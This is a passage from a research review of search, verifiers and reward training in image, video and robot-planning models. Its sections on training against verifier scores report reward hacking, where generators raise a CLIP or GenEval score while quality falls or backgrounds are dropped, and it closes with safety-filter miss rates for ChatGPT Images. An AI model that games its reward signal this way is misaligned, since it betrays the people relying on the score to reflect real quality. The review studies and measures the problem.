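| Mazes | A path | How far its points lie inside walls | Over 90% success in two large mazes |
| Simulated walking and running | The next action | Expected future reward | Average of 86.1, against 86.6 for the best specially trained method |
| Pictures from prompts | A picture | Whether objects have the right attributes and relations | Better than best-of-n for up to half the computation |

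Each domain used different parts of the same framework. The walking tasks combined local search with plain best-of-2 or best-of-4. The picture verifiers had no usable gradient, so only tree search was possible. They were also the benchmark's own graders, which inflates the result.

In the maze, the verifier gives the highest possible score of 1 to any path with no point inside a wall, even if one point lies on the near side of a wall and the next on the far side. Zhang and colleagues say that the verifier alone cannot produce a successful plan. The generator has to supply the continuity, which it learned from paths that do not jump through walls. A bridge verifier that checked each panel separately would similarly be unable to tell whether the third panel follows from the second.

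They also found a simple defence against verifier hacking, which is to use one image classifier for the gradient and another to choose among the candidates. In a test on two ImageNet categories with eight candidates, a third classifier recognised the intended category in 49.2 percent of the pictures, compared with 35.8 percent when they used one classifier for both.

### Scoring appearance and scoring consequences

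The search program treats every score as a number to maximise, whether it is for a picture or an action. A score for a picture's linework depends only on the picture, but a score for an action is a prediction that later events can show to be wrong. If the robot takes a highly scored action and the blocks scatter, the score was wrong, even if the video was sharp and the blocks in it looked real.

A verifier's input does not determine which kind of score it gives. The value function in Video Language Planning scores a picture, as an aesthetic predictor does, but its score concerns consequences because the picture is a forecast generated from the current camera image and a particular action. A verifier can also score an action without any picture of the outcome. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, distinguishes systems that score candidate actions directly from those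 that use a world model, which predicts how the surroundings will change, and score the predicted result. Direct scores can still concern consequences if the verifier has learned in training which actions tend to succeed.

Better-looking forecasts need not be more useful for planning. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual and aesthetic scores but improved little on measures specific to robots. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested video models inside a loop that proposes actions, simulates them, picks one and carries it out. Adding a video model generally helped. When a robot had to identify a partly hidden object, the best commercial model raised accuracy from 50.3 percent to 64.8 percent, and the robot needed fewer moves. Success depended more on whether the video followed the action it was supposed to show than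 on how good it looked. Training a generator on recorded actions and their results also helped more than switching to a stronger generator.

### A trained robot policy as the source of proposals

Robot policies now also serve as generators. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, and outputs a short sequence of movements. The robot normally carries out the first sequence the model produces. *DiVeR* (2026) instead treats the model as a random source of plausible behaviour and uses a learned verifier to choose among its samples, which is best-of-n applied to movements instead of pictures.

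Neary, Younis and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search*, introduce VLAPS, which runs a Monte Carlo tree search in a simulator. The search chooses from a library of about 2,000 movement sequences. A typical solution takes about 100 choices, so a blind search would face some 2,000¹⁰⁰ possibilities. To narrow the search, the policy suggests a movement at each point in the tree, and VLAPS mostly draws candidates from the library that are similar to the suggestion. The simulator plays out each candidate the search tries, and the policy then continues from there. The search ends when a simulated run completes the task. If time runs out first, VLAPS picks the movement it tried most often.

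The gains depended on the policy. Neary and colleagues saved it at several stages of training and tested each version with and without search, allowing up to 600 seconds per task:

| Task set | Training steps | Policy alone (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-Spatial | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Libero-Spatial | 50,000 | 34 | 97 |
| Libero-Object | 10,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Libero-Object | 50,000 | 6 | 73 |
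| Libero-Object | 200,000 | 19 | 54 |

Search can do little for a policy that almost never succeeds, just as best-of-n cannot find a bridge that the generator never draws. If the policy succeeds occasionally, search can make it succeed often. The amount of search also varies, because it stops at once if the policy's own suggestion works in the simulator.

VLAPS is unusual in that its forecasts come from the same simulator that tests the robot, so they are never wrong. Its verifier checks whether the simulated task is complete. The results therefore show what search can add when neither the forecaster nor the verifier makes mistakes. A real robot would have to rely on less accurate forecasts and checks.

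VLAPS does not estimate how promising an unfinished run is. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network trained to predict, from the policy's internal activations, whether the policy will go on to succeed, with a slight discount for delay. Over five sets of tasks, the policy alone succeeded 60.2 percent of the time. With 600 seconds of search, VLAPS and V-VLAPS both reached 87.4 percent. With 1,800 seconds, V-VLAPS reached 91.6 percent and VLAPS 88.4 percent. Each set had only 100 trials, so small differences may be due to chance.

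The extra time probably mattered because early estimates were nearly useless. On three hard tasks, 13 of the new version's 15 failures came from searches that ran out of time before the robot's first move. In those searches, the candidates' predicted values all lay between −0.01 and 0.02, too close together to guide a choice. Verifiers that score half-denoised pictures have the same difficulty.

### When the forecast comes from a learned model

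Outside a simulator, the search has to rely on learned forecasts. *WorldPlanner* (2025) runs a Monte Carlo tree search over a learned visual world model on real robots, with a diffusion model proposing the actions. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) uses two copies of an adapted video model. One proposes actions, and the other, trained further, predicts the resulting state and its value. For each proposed action, the second copy predicts three future states and estimates the value of each five times. The robot then takes the action with the highest estimated value.

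An audit of that system found no benefit from choosing among candidate actions. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, returned a simulator to each of 263 situations and played out eight candidate actions twice. Choosing by predicted value did 1.66 percentage points worse than choosing at random. Even a selector that knew the outcomes gained only 1.40 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. In 82 percent of the situations, every candidate led to the same outcome. Rawal and colleagues similarly found that image searches did better when their candidates were more varied. The audit covers one system on one set of tasks, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that planning fails in general. They also found a bug that silently scrambled the simulated camera images, much more often when the system was planning than when it acted directly,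 so anyone who missed the bug could have mistaken its effects for a failure of the search.

Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Illusion*, address the forecast itself. They worked with models that generate an action and a video of its result together, and found that the two need not match. In one case the video showed a banana staying near the gripper, while the real movement knocked it away. Their method, WISE, generates four such pairs and scores each on three things:

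- whether the movements are smooth and within the robot's limits;
- whether the movements match those that another model infers from the video;
- how much progress the last frame shows.

The robot carries out the best action sequence, looks again and repeats. On ten tasks in the RoboLab simulator, success rose from 6 percent to 24 percent. Scoring by progress alone, which assumes the video is right, gave 20 percent, and checking only that action and video match gave 16. The difference between 20 and 24 percent is two successes in 50 trials, which is weak evidence that the checks add much to the progress score. On a second benchmark with 2,000 trials, success rose from 75.1 to 78.3 percent. A match shows only that the action and the video agree, and both can be wrong about the banana.

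### Acting, looking and planning again

The systems differ in whether anything acts on the winning candidate and whether they plan again after seeing the result. Planning again is useful because even a good forecast goes out of date.

| System | What the score concerns | Carried out? | Plans again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n on pictures | The picture | No | No |
| Diffuser in mazes | No score, only a fixed start and end | Yes | No |
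| Diffuser with a reward | Predicted total reward | Yes | After each action |
| Video Language Planning | Steps left after the predicted video | Yes | After the first video of each plan |
| VLAPS | Success in a simulator | Yes | Unless the search has found a complete solution |
| WISE | Mainly progress in the predicted video | Yes | After each action sequence |

Diffuser did very well in mazes without replanning, probably because nothing in a maze moves and the model had been trained on many routes through it. Replanning matters more when small errors add up. Du and colleagues replan because their controller cannot follow a long video accurately, and because one plan may be too short to finish the task.

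In the building case, a system like Video Language Planning would start from a photograph of the site. It would propose possible next actions, such as pouring the eastern pier, generate videos of the results, and estimate from each video how much work remained. The machines would carry out only the winning action. If the next photograph showed that the pier had settled by four centimetres, the new search would start from the lowered pier. In Demski's terms, this is control with selection inside it. The planning is divided among the video model, which forecasts the results, the value function, which ranks the forecasts, and the camera, whose photographs correct them.

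Photographs also limit what such a system can respond to. Du and colleagues acknowledge that images leave out properties such as mass. A soft riverbed may look the same as a firm one. The video model would then draw a pier standing on it, the value function would count the pier as progress, and the system could detect the error only after the pier began to sink.

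## Whether the generator itself can plan

Diffuser's maze routes suggest that a generator may do more than supply proposals, which is its role in the whole-system view. A generator that draws a good route, or a bridge whose piers come before its deck, might have run an internal search, in which the network represents several candidates, rates them and drops the worse ones. Or it might have used a learned shortcut, as in amortised optimization, and produced an answer without comparing candidates. The finished picture could be the same in both cases.

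### When the layout settles

*CAST* (2026) measured how early the content of a picture takes shape. At each denoising step, it used CLIP to compare the clean-image estimate with the prompt. The match rose steeply and then levelled off. The bend in the curve came 11 percent of the way through denoising for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 percent for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 percent for FLUX.2-dev. By then the estimates showed the main layout. In a run of 50 steps, the panels of the bridge diagram would therefore be in place by about step 6 to 11, depending on the model.

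An early layout is evidence of neither a search nor a shortcut, because any picture that sharpens from a blur has a layout before it has details like rivets. But its timing suggests that if the generator compares arrangements of piers, it probably does so in the first fifth of the run.

The design of many video generators would allow such weighing. As *Memento* (2026) points out, each denoising step updates every frame in the clip using the current estimates of all the others, including later ones, so the opening of a video can adapt to its ending. Generators that produce a video piece by piece cannot do this, because later pieces build on earlier ones that are already fixed. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) tries to restore some of this ability by drafting a coarse version that the model can still revise before it adds detail.

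### Mazes and puzzles in Veo 3

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested Google's video model Veo 3 on puzzles, giving it a picture and written instructions but no training on the tasks. In one test, it had to generate a video of a red circle sliding along the white paths of a maze to a green circle. A program tracked the red circle frame by frame and rejected any video in which the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. Veo 3 solved 78 percent of 5×5 mazes, and its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14 percent.

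These scores count a maze as solved if any of ten videos was correct. The program that checks the path therefore works as a perfect verifier in a best-of-ten search. If all the mazes were equally hard, a 78 percent success rate over ten attempts would mean a single-attempt rate of

1 − (1 − 0.78)^(1/10) ≈ 0.14

If some mazes were harder than others, the average for single attempts would be higher, but never above 78 percent. The same calculation gives Veo 2 a minimum of 1.5 percent. The generator clearly improved, but selection outside the generator may account for much of the 78 percent.

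Wiedemer and colleagues also report single-attempt success rates for other puzzles, based on twelve videos each. Veo 3 completed a 4×4 Sudoku 67 percent of the time, drove a robot to a marked area 58 percent of the time and led a mouse through a maze to the cheese 17 percent of the time. The Sudoku result is weak evidence of the video generator's own ability, because a language model rewrites the prompts first and probably supplied the solution. For the main maze test, the researchers checked that a language model could not reliably find the path from the picture alone.

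"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" suggests that Veo 3 reasons from frame to frame, much as a language model reasons in a sequence of written steps. The image generator Nano Banana drew the whole path through a maze in one edit. It did at least as well as Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones, so separate frames may help with some mazes but aren't always necessary.

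Some of Veo 3's failures look more like a misapplied rule than an unlucky search. On analogies that required rotating or reflecting an object, it did worse than random guessing among three options. Taking the majority answer from ten attempts lowered its score further, so the errors were systematic.

### Two routes in the same blur

In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked for candidate solutions inside the denoising process by decoding video models' clean-image estimates as the models worked on puzzles. In one maze, the early estimates showed faint traces of a robot along an upper and a lower route, and then the upper trace faded. In a game of noughts and crosses, several squares lit up before only one remained. They inspected 200 examples by hand and found several candidates, side by side or superimposed, in 72 percent of them. They compare this to a breadth-first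 search, which explores many branches at once.

A simpler explanation is that the clean-image estimate averages all the videos that are still possible. If 60 percent of those videos take the lower route and the rest take the upper one, the estimate shows the robot at 60 percent strength on the lower route and 40 percent on the upper. As the noise falls, fewer videos remain possible and one trace fades. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Explore or Converge?* that a perfectly trained model's uncertainty about the finished picture decreases throughout generation. Any good denoiser would therefore show candidates fading, even if it never compared them.

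Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary blur has no clear meaning, while these candidates are coherent and fit the task. They also saw more candidates in a model fine-tuned on puzzles than in general video models. But an average of sensible solutions would also show those solutions, and fine-tuning on puzzles would make them more common in the average.

Overwriting the whole clip with noise at a single denoising step cut the fine-tuned model's score on a puzzle benchmark from 0.685 to below 0.3, while overwriting one frame at every step lowered it much less. This is good evidence that the answer develops over denoising steps rather than from frame to frame. But overwriting the whole clip would also erase an answer that the model had reached by a shortcut.

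Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, found little sign that video models weigh options over many denoising steps. In their mazes, an elf must reach a gift without falling into a lake. They used Wan2.2-14B, which takes 40 denoising steps, and compared where movement appeared in its clean-image estimates with where it appeared in the final video. On 4×4 mazes, the two patterns of movement were 93 percent similar after 5 steps and almost identical after 10. They then added fresh noise to early estimates and let the model finish again. The new routes differed from the old ones by at most 25 percent on their measure, compared with 68 percent for routes from different initial noises. Even fresh noise after the first step usually left the route much the same. If the model had been weighing routes over many steps, fresh noise should have changed the route more often.

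The early route was often poor. Candidates picked at random solved 40.7 percent of 4×4 mazes and 1.8 percent of 10×10 mazes. Success depended heavily on path length and hardly at all on the number of lakes, and it fell below 10 percent for paths of 13 moves or more. In some videos of long mazes, the gift moved closer to the elf or a second elf appeared beside the gift. Because the whole clip forms at once, an ending that matches the prompt may take shape before a legal path to it does. Other models also alter mazes. On ordinary mazes in *Reasoning via Video* (2025), Sora 2 scored 96.5 for fidelity to the maze, while two versions of Veo 3.1 scored 80.5 and 43.2.

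An outer search made up for some of these weaknesses. Newman and colleagues stopped each run early, scored the route that was already visible, and finished only the two best. This let them try 66 candidates instead of ten with 400 function evaluations. At least one of the two finished videos was correct for 19.7 percent of 10×10 mazes, compared with 9.9 percent for best-of-n. The generator rarely completed paths of 10 to 13 moves in a single video, but it could often complete them in stretches. Starting a new video from the last good frame raised success on these paths from 16 to 67 percent, though it took up to three times the computation.

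The maze results make a long internal search across denoising steps unlikely, but they don't rule out a brief comparison within the first few passes through the network. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, replacing the activations of one middle layer at the first step made the model pick out a different object. A single pass can therefore settle a choice, though it may do so without comparing alternatives.

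A more decisive experiment would look for an internal quantity that rates each possible route, then swap the ratings of two routes. If the video then followed the route given the higher rating, the network would be comparing candidates. If researchers found no such quantity, and extra denoising steps did not help with mazes longer than those in training, a shortcut would be more likely. One result already suggests a shortcut. When Wang and colleagues used a version of the puzzle model that takes 4 steps instead of 50, its score fell only from 0.685 to 0.605, so it kept most of its ability without a long run.

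### Training on the verifier's scores

The search methods described so far leave the generator's weights unchanged, so the next search for a bridge diagram starts from the same distribution. Reinforcement learning stores what the verifier favoured in the weights. An early method for diffusion models was DDPO, which Black and colleagues presented in 2024, and a widely used successor is Flow-GRPO, from 2025. Flow-GRPO works roughly as follows:

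1. The generator draws several pictures for the same prompt with a random sampler, and the program records every intermediate state.
2. The verifier scores the finished pictures.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Four bridge diagrams that score 2, 1, 1 and 0 get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the denoising steps that led to the best diagram become more likely and those that led to the worst become less likely.
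5. The updated generator draws new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

The first two operations are the same as in best-of-n. The fourth turns the search result into a training target. Since the sampler draws the next state xₜ₋₁ from a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σₜ, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to μ is

(xₜ₋₁ − μ) / σₜ²

Multiplying this by the advantage gives the direction in which training moves μ. The centre moves towards the states that random noise produced in the best run, and away from those in the worst. After many rounds, the generator tends to produce, without a search, images that once required one.

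*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that training of this kind raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 20 to 96 percent on GenEval, while DDPO failed to converge. The gain would look smaller in normal use, because the 20 percent was measured without classifier-free guidance. The training also optimized for GenEval, the same benchmark used to measure the gain.

Giving every denoising step the same final score is crude, since some steps may have contributed nothing to it. Yan and colleagues therefore use the verifier's score only in the middle of the process, after the chaotic early steps and before the structure is nearly final. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* instead turns a copy of the generator into a critic, which learns to predict the final score from a partly denoised latent. This raised the GenEval result to 98 percent. The critic's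 gradient can also steer generation after training. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, one steered image scored higher than the best of several unsteered ones, but with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it scored lower.

Without such steering, the trained generator can run without a verifier or a loop. Its proposals now depend on the verifier that trained it, so the whole-system argument can no longer rest on the assumption that they are independent of the goal. But the method doesn't make the generator compare pictures while it runs. The generator has therefore learned a shortcut, unless training has also produced an internal search.

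The pictures alone may not show whether a search loop was running. Ideal training with a KL penalty and ideal steering would both reach the tilted distribution, and so produce the same pictures in the same proportions. Replacing the verifier with one for brightness would distinguish them, because a search loop would return bright bridges immediately, while the trained generator would draw as before until someone retrained it.

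Detecting an internal search that training had produced would require a different experiment. Engineers could train a generator on bridges with up to five stages, ask it for bridges with nine, and see whether extra denoising steps improved the results. They could also look for a forecast of the score in the generator's activations, erase it, and check whether the images got worse. The critic shows that a copy of the generator can learn to make such forecasts, but not that the generator uses them when it produces an image.

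### Does a penalty for drifting prevent exploitation?

Training can also build the verifier's mistakes into the generator. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator on its CLIP score alone. After 400 training steps, that score rose by 7.3 percent, while two scores that predict human preference fell by 2.8 and 4.4 percent.

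The usual defence is a KL penalty, but *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that it mostly delays the problem. The penalty slowed the rise in score, but at similar scores, runs with and without it produced pictures with similar faults. Generators trained on GenEval drew the requested objects but simplified or omitted the background. Adding a human-preference score as a second goal kept the scenes richer for longer. Exploitation could still take over if training went on long enough, so the paper recommends stopping early.

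Other experiments are more favourable to the penalty. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that a penalty that adapts during training led to fewer blank white backgrounds while keeping scores high. *GARDO* (2025) applies the penalty selectively, depending on uncertainty, because a uniform one slows learning and discourages useful novelty. However, the loss in score can be small. When Flow-GRPO trained a model on PickScore, the score rose from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it.

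These findings may be compatible. A penalty would prevent the faults if it kept the score below the level at which they appear, while a weaker penalty would only delay them. Comparing runs at equal scores can't distinguish these cases, because it includes only the penalised runs that reached those scores.

Ba and colleagues trace part of the problem to using one target score for every prompt, although the best attainable score differs between prompts. As part of their remedy, they search before training by generating many candidates for each prompt and keeping those that no other candidate beats across all the verifiers. Those candidates' scores become the training target for that prompt. In human evaluations, the resulting generator won nearly 80 percent of comparisons.

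### A small network that supplies the noise

Noise optimization starts over for every picture, and some methods take more than ten minutes per picture. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) train a small network f to produce improved noise in a single pass. The generator g, a fast model that needs only one or a few steps, stays frozen.

In each round of training, the program draws an ordinary noise ε, and f proposes an adjustment to it. The generator turns the adjusted noise into a picture and the verifier gives it a score r. The program then traces the gradient of the score back through the verifier and the generator, and changes the weights of f to reduce the average of

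½ · ‖f(ε)‖² − r(g(ε + f(ε)))

The first term discourages large adjustments, and the second rewards high scores. If f changes only slowly with its input, the average of the first term approximates the KL divergence between the adjusted noises and ordinary ones. Because the generator is fixed, the divergence between the resulting pictures and the pictures it usually makes can't exceed the divergence between the noises.

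This method trains f to raise the average score over many noises, not to copy winning noises collected from finished searches. A search adjusts only one noise to raise one picture's score. Ideally, training produces a tilted distribution of noises, in which each noise is more likely the higher its picture scores. The unchanged generator turns these noises into the tilted distribution of pictures.

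Eyring and colleagues tested the method on three fast generators and achieved much of the improvement that noise optimization gives, with a small fraction of the computation. However, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* cites an earlier hypothesis that direct access to the gradient of a verifier's score makes training methods exploit the verifier more readily.

Of the methods considered here, this is the clearest case of a learned shortcut, because f makes one adjustment and produces no alternatives. What the generator can do also depends on whether f counts as part of it. The frozen part would draw the same picture from the same noise whether or not anyone had trained f, but together with f it forms a generator whose proposals favour high scores without a verifier or a loop. To measure how much of the search f has replaced, one could run noise optimization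 on f's outputs for unfamiliar prompts. If the score rose much further, f would have learned only part of what the search can do.

### Redrawing without a score

*Inference-Time Scaling in Diffusion Models through Iterative Partial Refinement* (Kang, Yoon and Ahn, 2026) presents a method that improves finished pictures without a verifier. It needs a generator that can hold different parts of a picture at different noise levels. The method picks some parts at random, replaces them with noise, and has the generator redraw them using the rest of the picture as context. It keeps the new version whether it is better or worse, then repeats the process with other parts.

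The main test used Sudoku grids of handwritten digits with at most 26 of the 81 cells given. The generator alone produced a valid grid 55.8 percent of the time. After 50 rounds of redrawing a quarter of the open cells, 75.0 percent of the grids were valid.

| Variant | Valid grids after 50 rounds (%) |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the open cells each round | 72.6 |
| A quarter each round | 75.0 |
| Half each round | 54.2 |
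| The same quarter every round | 57.0 |

Redrawing half the cells probably discards too much correct context, while always redrawing the same quarter leaves errors elsewhere untouched. It made little difference whether the redrawing used fresh noise or the original noise. The method also repaired grids that had been valid until Kang and colleagues swapped up to nine pairs of cells, though heavier damage took more rounds. In a harder task, where two digits in a picture had to match the number of polygons it contained and the number of corners they had, accuracy rose from 15.4 to 27.4 percent.

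The method can improve the grids without comparing them because valid grids are more stable. If a digit clashes with its row, redrawing it with the row in view will often fix the clash, whereas redrawing part of a valid grid will often give the same digits again. Suppose each round repairs a faulty grid with probability a and spoils a valid one with probability b. Over many rounds, the share of valid grids approaches

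a / (a + b)

A share of 75 percent requires repairs to be three times as likely as damage.

This method uses computation inefficiently when a reliable check exists. Fifty rounds add about 12.5 times the computation used to generate the original grid. If every puzzle had the same 55.8 percent chance of success, two independent attempts and a perfect checker would produce a valid grid 80 percent of the time. The method is more useful when no good verifier is available.

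The improvement comes from repeated correction, which is closer to Demski's control than to selection, so it is not evidence of an internal search or of a shortcut that has replaced one. The outer loop only chooses where to redraw, so any knowledge of Sudoku must be in the generator. That knowledge could consist of learned shortcuts for completing rows, columns and boxes. One could test for internal search by comparing the generator's accuracy on cells whose digits follow directly from their neighbours with its accuracy on cells that can be filled only by trying a digit and following its consequences. Equal accuracy on both would make internal search more likely.

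Another experiment could test whether redrawing produces images that follow the rules or images that resemble the training data. If every training grid broke the same rule in one corner, redrawing would probably restore that error whenever someone corrected it. Likewise, redrawing the third panel of a bridge diagram might restore a missing pier that appears in the second and fourth, but it would probably keep a floating deck if the generator's training drawings often contained one.

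## Image systems run by a reasoning model that checks and redraws

When a search redraws random parts of a bridge diagram, many of the redraws fall on panels that were already right. A model that can inspect the diagram and write "the deck in the third panel has no pier under it" can direct the next attempt at the fault. Several recent systems use such a model, usually a vision-language model, to control the search. It turns the request into requirements or steps, calls the generator, inspects the result and decides whether to edit the picture, draw a new one or stop. The model and the programs that make these decisions with it form the controller. For local changes, the controller calls an image editor.

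### One cycle of EPIC

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, give the example of a prompt for three red cups to the left of four blue bowls. A vision-language model reads the prompt once and splits it into five requirements: three cups, four bowls, red cups, blue bowls, and cups to the left of bowls. This list stays fixed for the rest of the search. The model also rewords the prompt in several ways, which gives later attempts some variety. Then the cycle begins:

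1. The generator draws a picture from one of the rewordings.
2. Separate tools mark each requirement as satisfied, violated or uncertain. An object detector counts the cups, the positions of the detected objects show which are on the left, and an image-text model compares each object with its description.
3. If the picture satisfies every requirement, EPIC returns it.
4. Otherwise, fixed rules pick a failed requirement and choose between editing the picture and drawing a new one.
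5. The tools check the result against the same list, and the cycle repeats until a picture passes or the system has made 32 calls to the generator or editor.

Suppose the first picture shows two red cups to the left of four blue bowls. The detector has already found cups, so the rules have the editor add one. If the new cup is green, the next edit recolours it. If the cups were on the right instead, EPIC would draw a new picture, because correcting a spatial relation often means changing the whole layout. It also starts over when an edit brings no improvement. For some requirements that keep failing the automatic check, a language model can overrule the tools and accept the picture. If the budget runs out, EPIC returns the best partly correct picture it has found.

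Mun and colleagues tested the system on GenEval2, a set of 800 prompts with varying numbers of requirements. The main score for each prompt is the geometric mean of the estimated probabilities that the image meets each requirement, so one failure lowers it sharply. If four probabilities are 0.9 and one is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the geometric mean is 0.37. In the table, RAISE is an earlier system in which a language model revises the list of requirements after each round.

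| Method | Whole-prompt score (%) | Average per requirement (%) | Generator and editor calls | Language-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 34.2 | 79.1 | 1 | None |
| Best of 32 | 41.6 | 82.4 | 32 | Not counted |
| RAISE | 52.2 | 86.3 | 19.8 | 9.1 |
| EPIC | 71.5 | 90.3 | 13.6 | 2.5 |

Editing accounts for only part of EPIC's lead. When Mun and colleagues removed it, the system still scored 64.0, 22 points above best-of-32. That version is close to best-of-n with a stopping rule, since every new picture comes from a rewording written before the search began. Itemised checks and varied prompts therefore seem to matter most. Removing only the rewordings lowered the score to 59.7. Choosing at random between editing and redrawing gave 65.9, so the rules for choosing add about six points. Replacing the specialised tools with a language model's judgement gave 63.7. That version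 made fewer than six pictures per prompt on average, probably because it accepted faulty ones too early.

The large gains may not carry over to ordinary prompts. On 600 natural-language prompts from another benchmark, EPIC scored 83.3 percent, compared with 81.1 for a single picture and 85.2 for RAISE, and none of EPIC's differences from other methods was statistically significant. People who compared its pictures with those of four other methods on DrawBench showed no significant preference. Gaps in the list of requirements EPIC draws up first may explain part of this. An audit by another model found the list complete for 98 percent of GenEval2 prompts but only 74 percent of DrawBench prompts. For the bridge diagram, the list could include five panels and a deck above the piers, but not whether one stage of construction can follow another, because EPIC's requirements cover only objects,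 counts, attributes, positions, scenes and text.

### What a written criticism adds to a score

A score of 0.7 is enough to rank a picture, but an editor needs an instruction it can act on, such as "add one red cup", which leaves the rest of the picture in place. A simple model shows how much such instructions can reduce the number of pictures a search needs. Suppose a prompt has five requirements, each with an independent 50 percent chance of holding in a new picture. All five hold in one picture out of 32, so a search that only draws and checks needs 32 pictures on average, even with a perfect verifier. Now suppose that an edit fixes the requirement it targets half the time and never damages the others. The first picture has 2.5 faults on average and each takes an average of two edits to fix, so the search needs about six pictures, including the first.

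Later pictures then depend on earlier verdicts, so the limits on best-of-n, such as the maximum of log₂ n bits that a verifier can contribute, no longer apply. In EPIC, marking five requirements with one of three marks each allows 3⁵ = 243 verdicts, or up to 7.9 bits per round, and any of them can change what the system makes next. Editing can also produce pictures that the generator almost never draws in one attempt, perhaps including a bridge with every pier in place.

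The same dependence gives a mistaken verdict more influence. In best-of-n, the search loses one good candidate to a false criticism. In an editing loop, a detector that overlooks one of three cups causes the editor to add a fourth. If the detector overlooks the same cup again, it counts three and the spoiled picture passes. Such errors are plausible, since an audit of 1,000 of EPIC's verdicts found that its tools recognised only 61.8 percent of the requirements that pictures met. When the tools marked a requirement as satisfied, they were right 91.7 percent of the time. Mun and colleagues keep the list of requirements fixed because, in a system that can revise the list, as RAISE does, one wrong judgement may change the goal for every later round.

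EPIC uses a generator and an editor without training them for this work. Reflect-DiT and ReflectionFlow, both from 2025, instead train the image generator to use criticism. Reflect-DiT gives the generator its earlier pictures with written comments on them. ReflectionFlow trains on examples that combine a flawed picture, a written reflection on its faults and a better version. Unlike in best-of-n, the generator itself receives the verdict, though the criticism still comes from another model. One could test whether the generator also judges the criticism by giving it a correct picture of three cups with the comment that one is missing. A generator that only follows comments would add a fourth cup.

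### Editing the result or returning to the original

Repeated edits can also damage a picture gradually. *EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from UC San Diego and Adobe, compared two ways of using four image generations on an editing request. Sequential refinement kept editing its own latest result in response to written feedback. Parallel search made two candidates from the original photograph and, if a judge accepted neither, revised the instruction and made two more from the same original. Professional Photoshop users compared the results for 144 requests and preferred parallel search in 102 cases and sequential refinement in 28, with 14 ties.

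This result is stronger evidence against building on flawed pictures than against written criticism, because the parallel search also revised its instruction after a failure. It may not apply to generating pictures from a prompt, because an edit, unlike a new picture, has to stay faithful to a source photograph. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which sequential refinement improved newly generated pictures.

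EditAgent splits a request into ordered steps, such as removing the people in the background and then making the scene look like sunset. For each step, it selects suitable methods from a pool that includes a general editor, an object remover and brightness controls. Each method makes at least one candidate from the same source picture. A vision-language model compares the candidates and either accepts one, which becomes the source for the next step, or gives feedback for another attempt. After every round of user requests, the model checks whether the new edits have undone earlier ones. If they have, the system attempts a repair.

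The judge sees each candidate with a record of measurements, such as a map of what changed, close-ups of the edited area and the shift in brightness. Xu and colleagues tested the judge on 515 sets of candidates that each contained at least one usable edit. It picked a usable one 71.6 percent of the time when it scored candidates separately, 73.6 percent when it compared them side by side, and 81.3 percent when it also had the records. On enhancement edits, where the right result differs little from the source, side-by-side comparison lowered accuracy from 65.0 to 36.8 percent, and adding the records raised it to 80.3 percent.

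A wider choice of tools helped more than extra samples. On a benchmark with three successive rounds of requests, the general editor alone scored 47.6. Adding a controller that could plan, check and retry with that editor raised the score to 49.4, and adding the specialised tools raised it to 52.4. The complete system scored 55.5. When Xu and colleagues replaced the tools with eight copies of the general editor but kept the side-by-side comparison, the score was 49.0. The complete system takes roughly ten times as long as the editor alone. *BluePixel* (2026) describes a similar design that uses feedback both to guide further edits and to choose the final picture.

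### Thinking mode in ChatGPT Images

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 with a standard mode and a thinking mode. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* reports that in thinking mode the system reasons before it draws, can search the web, and can produce up to eight consistent pictures from one prompt. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* adds that it can plan layouts and verify its own work. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the product describes reasoning and tool use but no cycle of checking and redrawing. These sources therefore give clearer evidence that the system plans before drawing than that it corrects pictures afterwards.

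The card describes one filter that checks the prompt and another that checks the images that go into and come out of the generator. If a filter detects a violation, it blocks the request or the image. OpenAI tested both modes on 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that break its policies, and repeated them in thinking mode because the first run produced so few violations. A separate grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus.

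| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of those caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by at least one filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations that both filters missed, out of all images | 27 (0.87%) | 58 (0.84%) |
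| Safe results | 99.1% | 99.2% |

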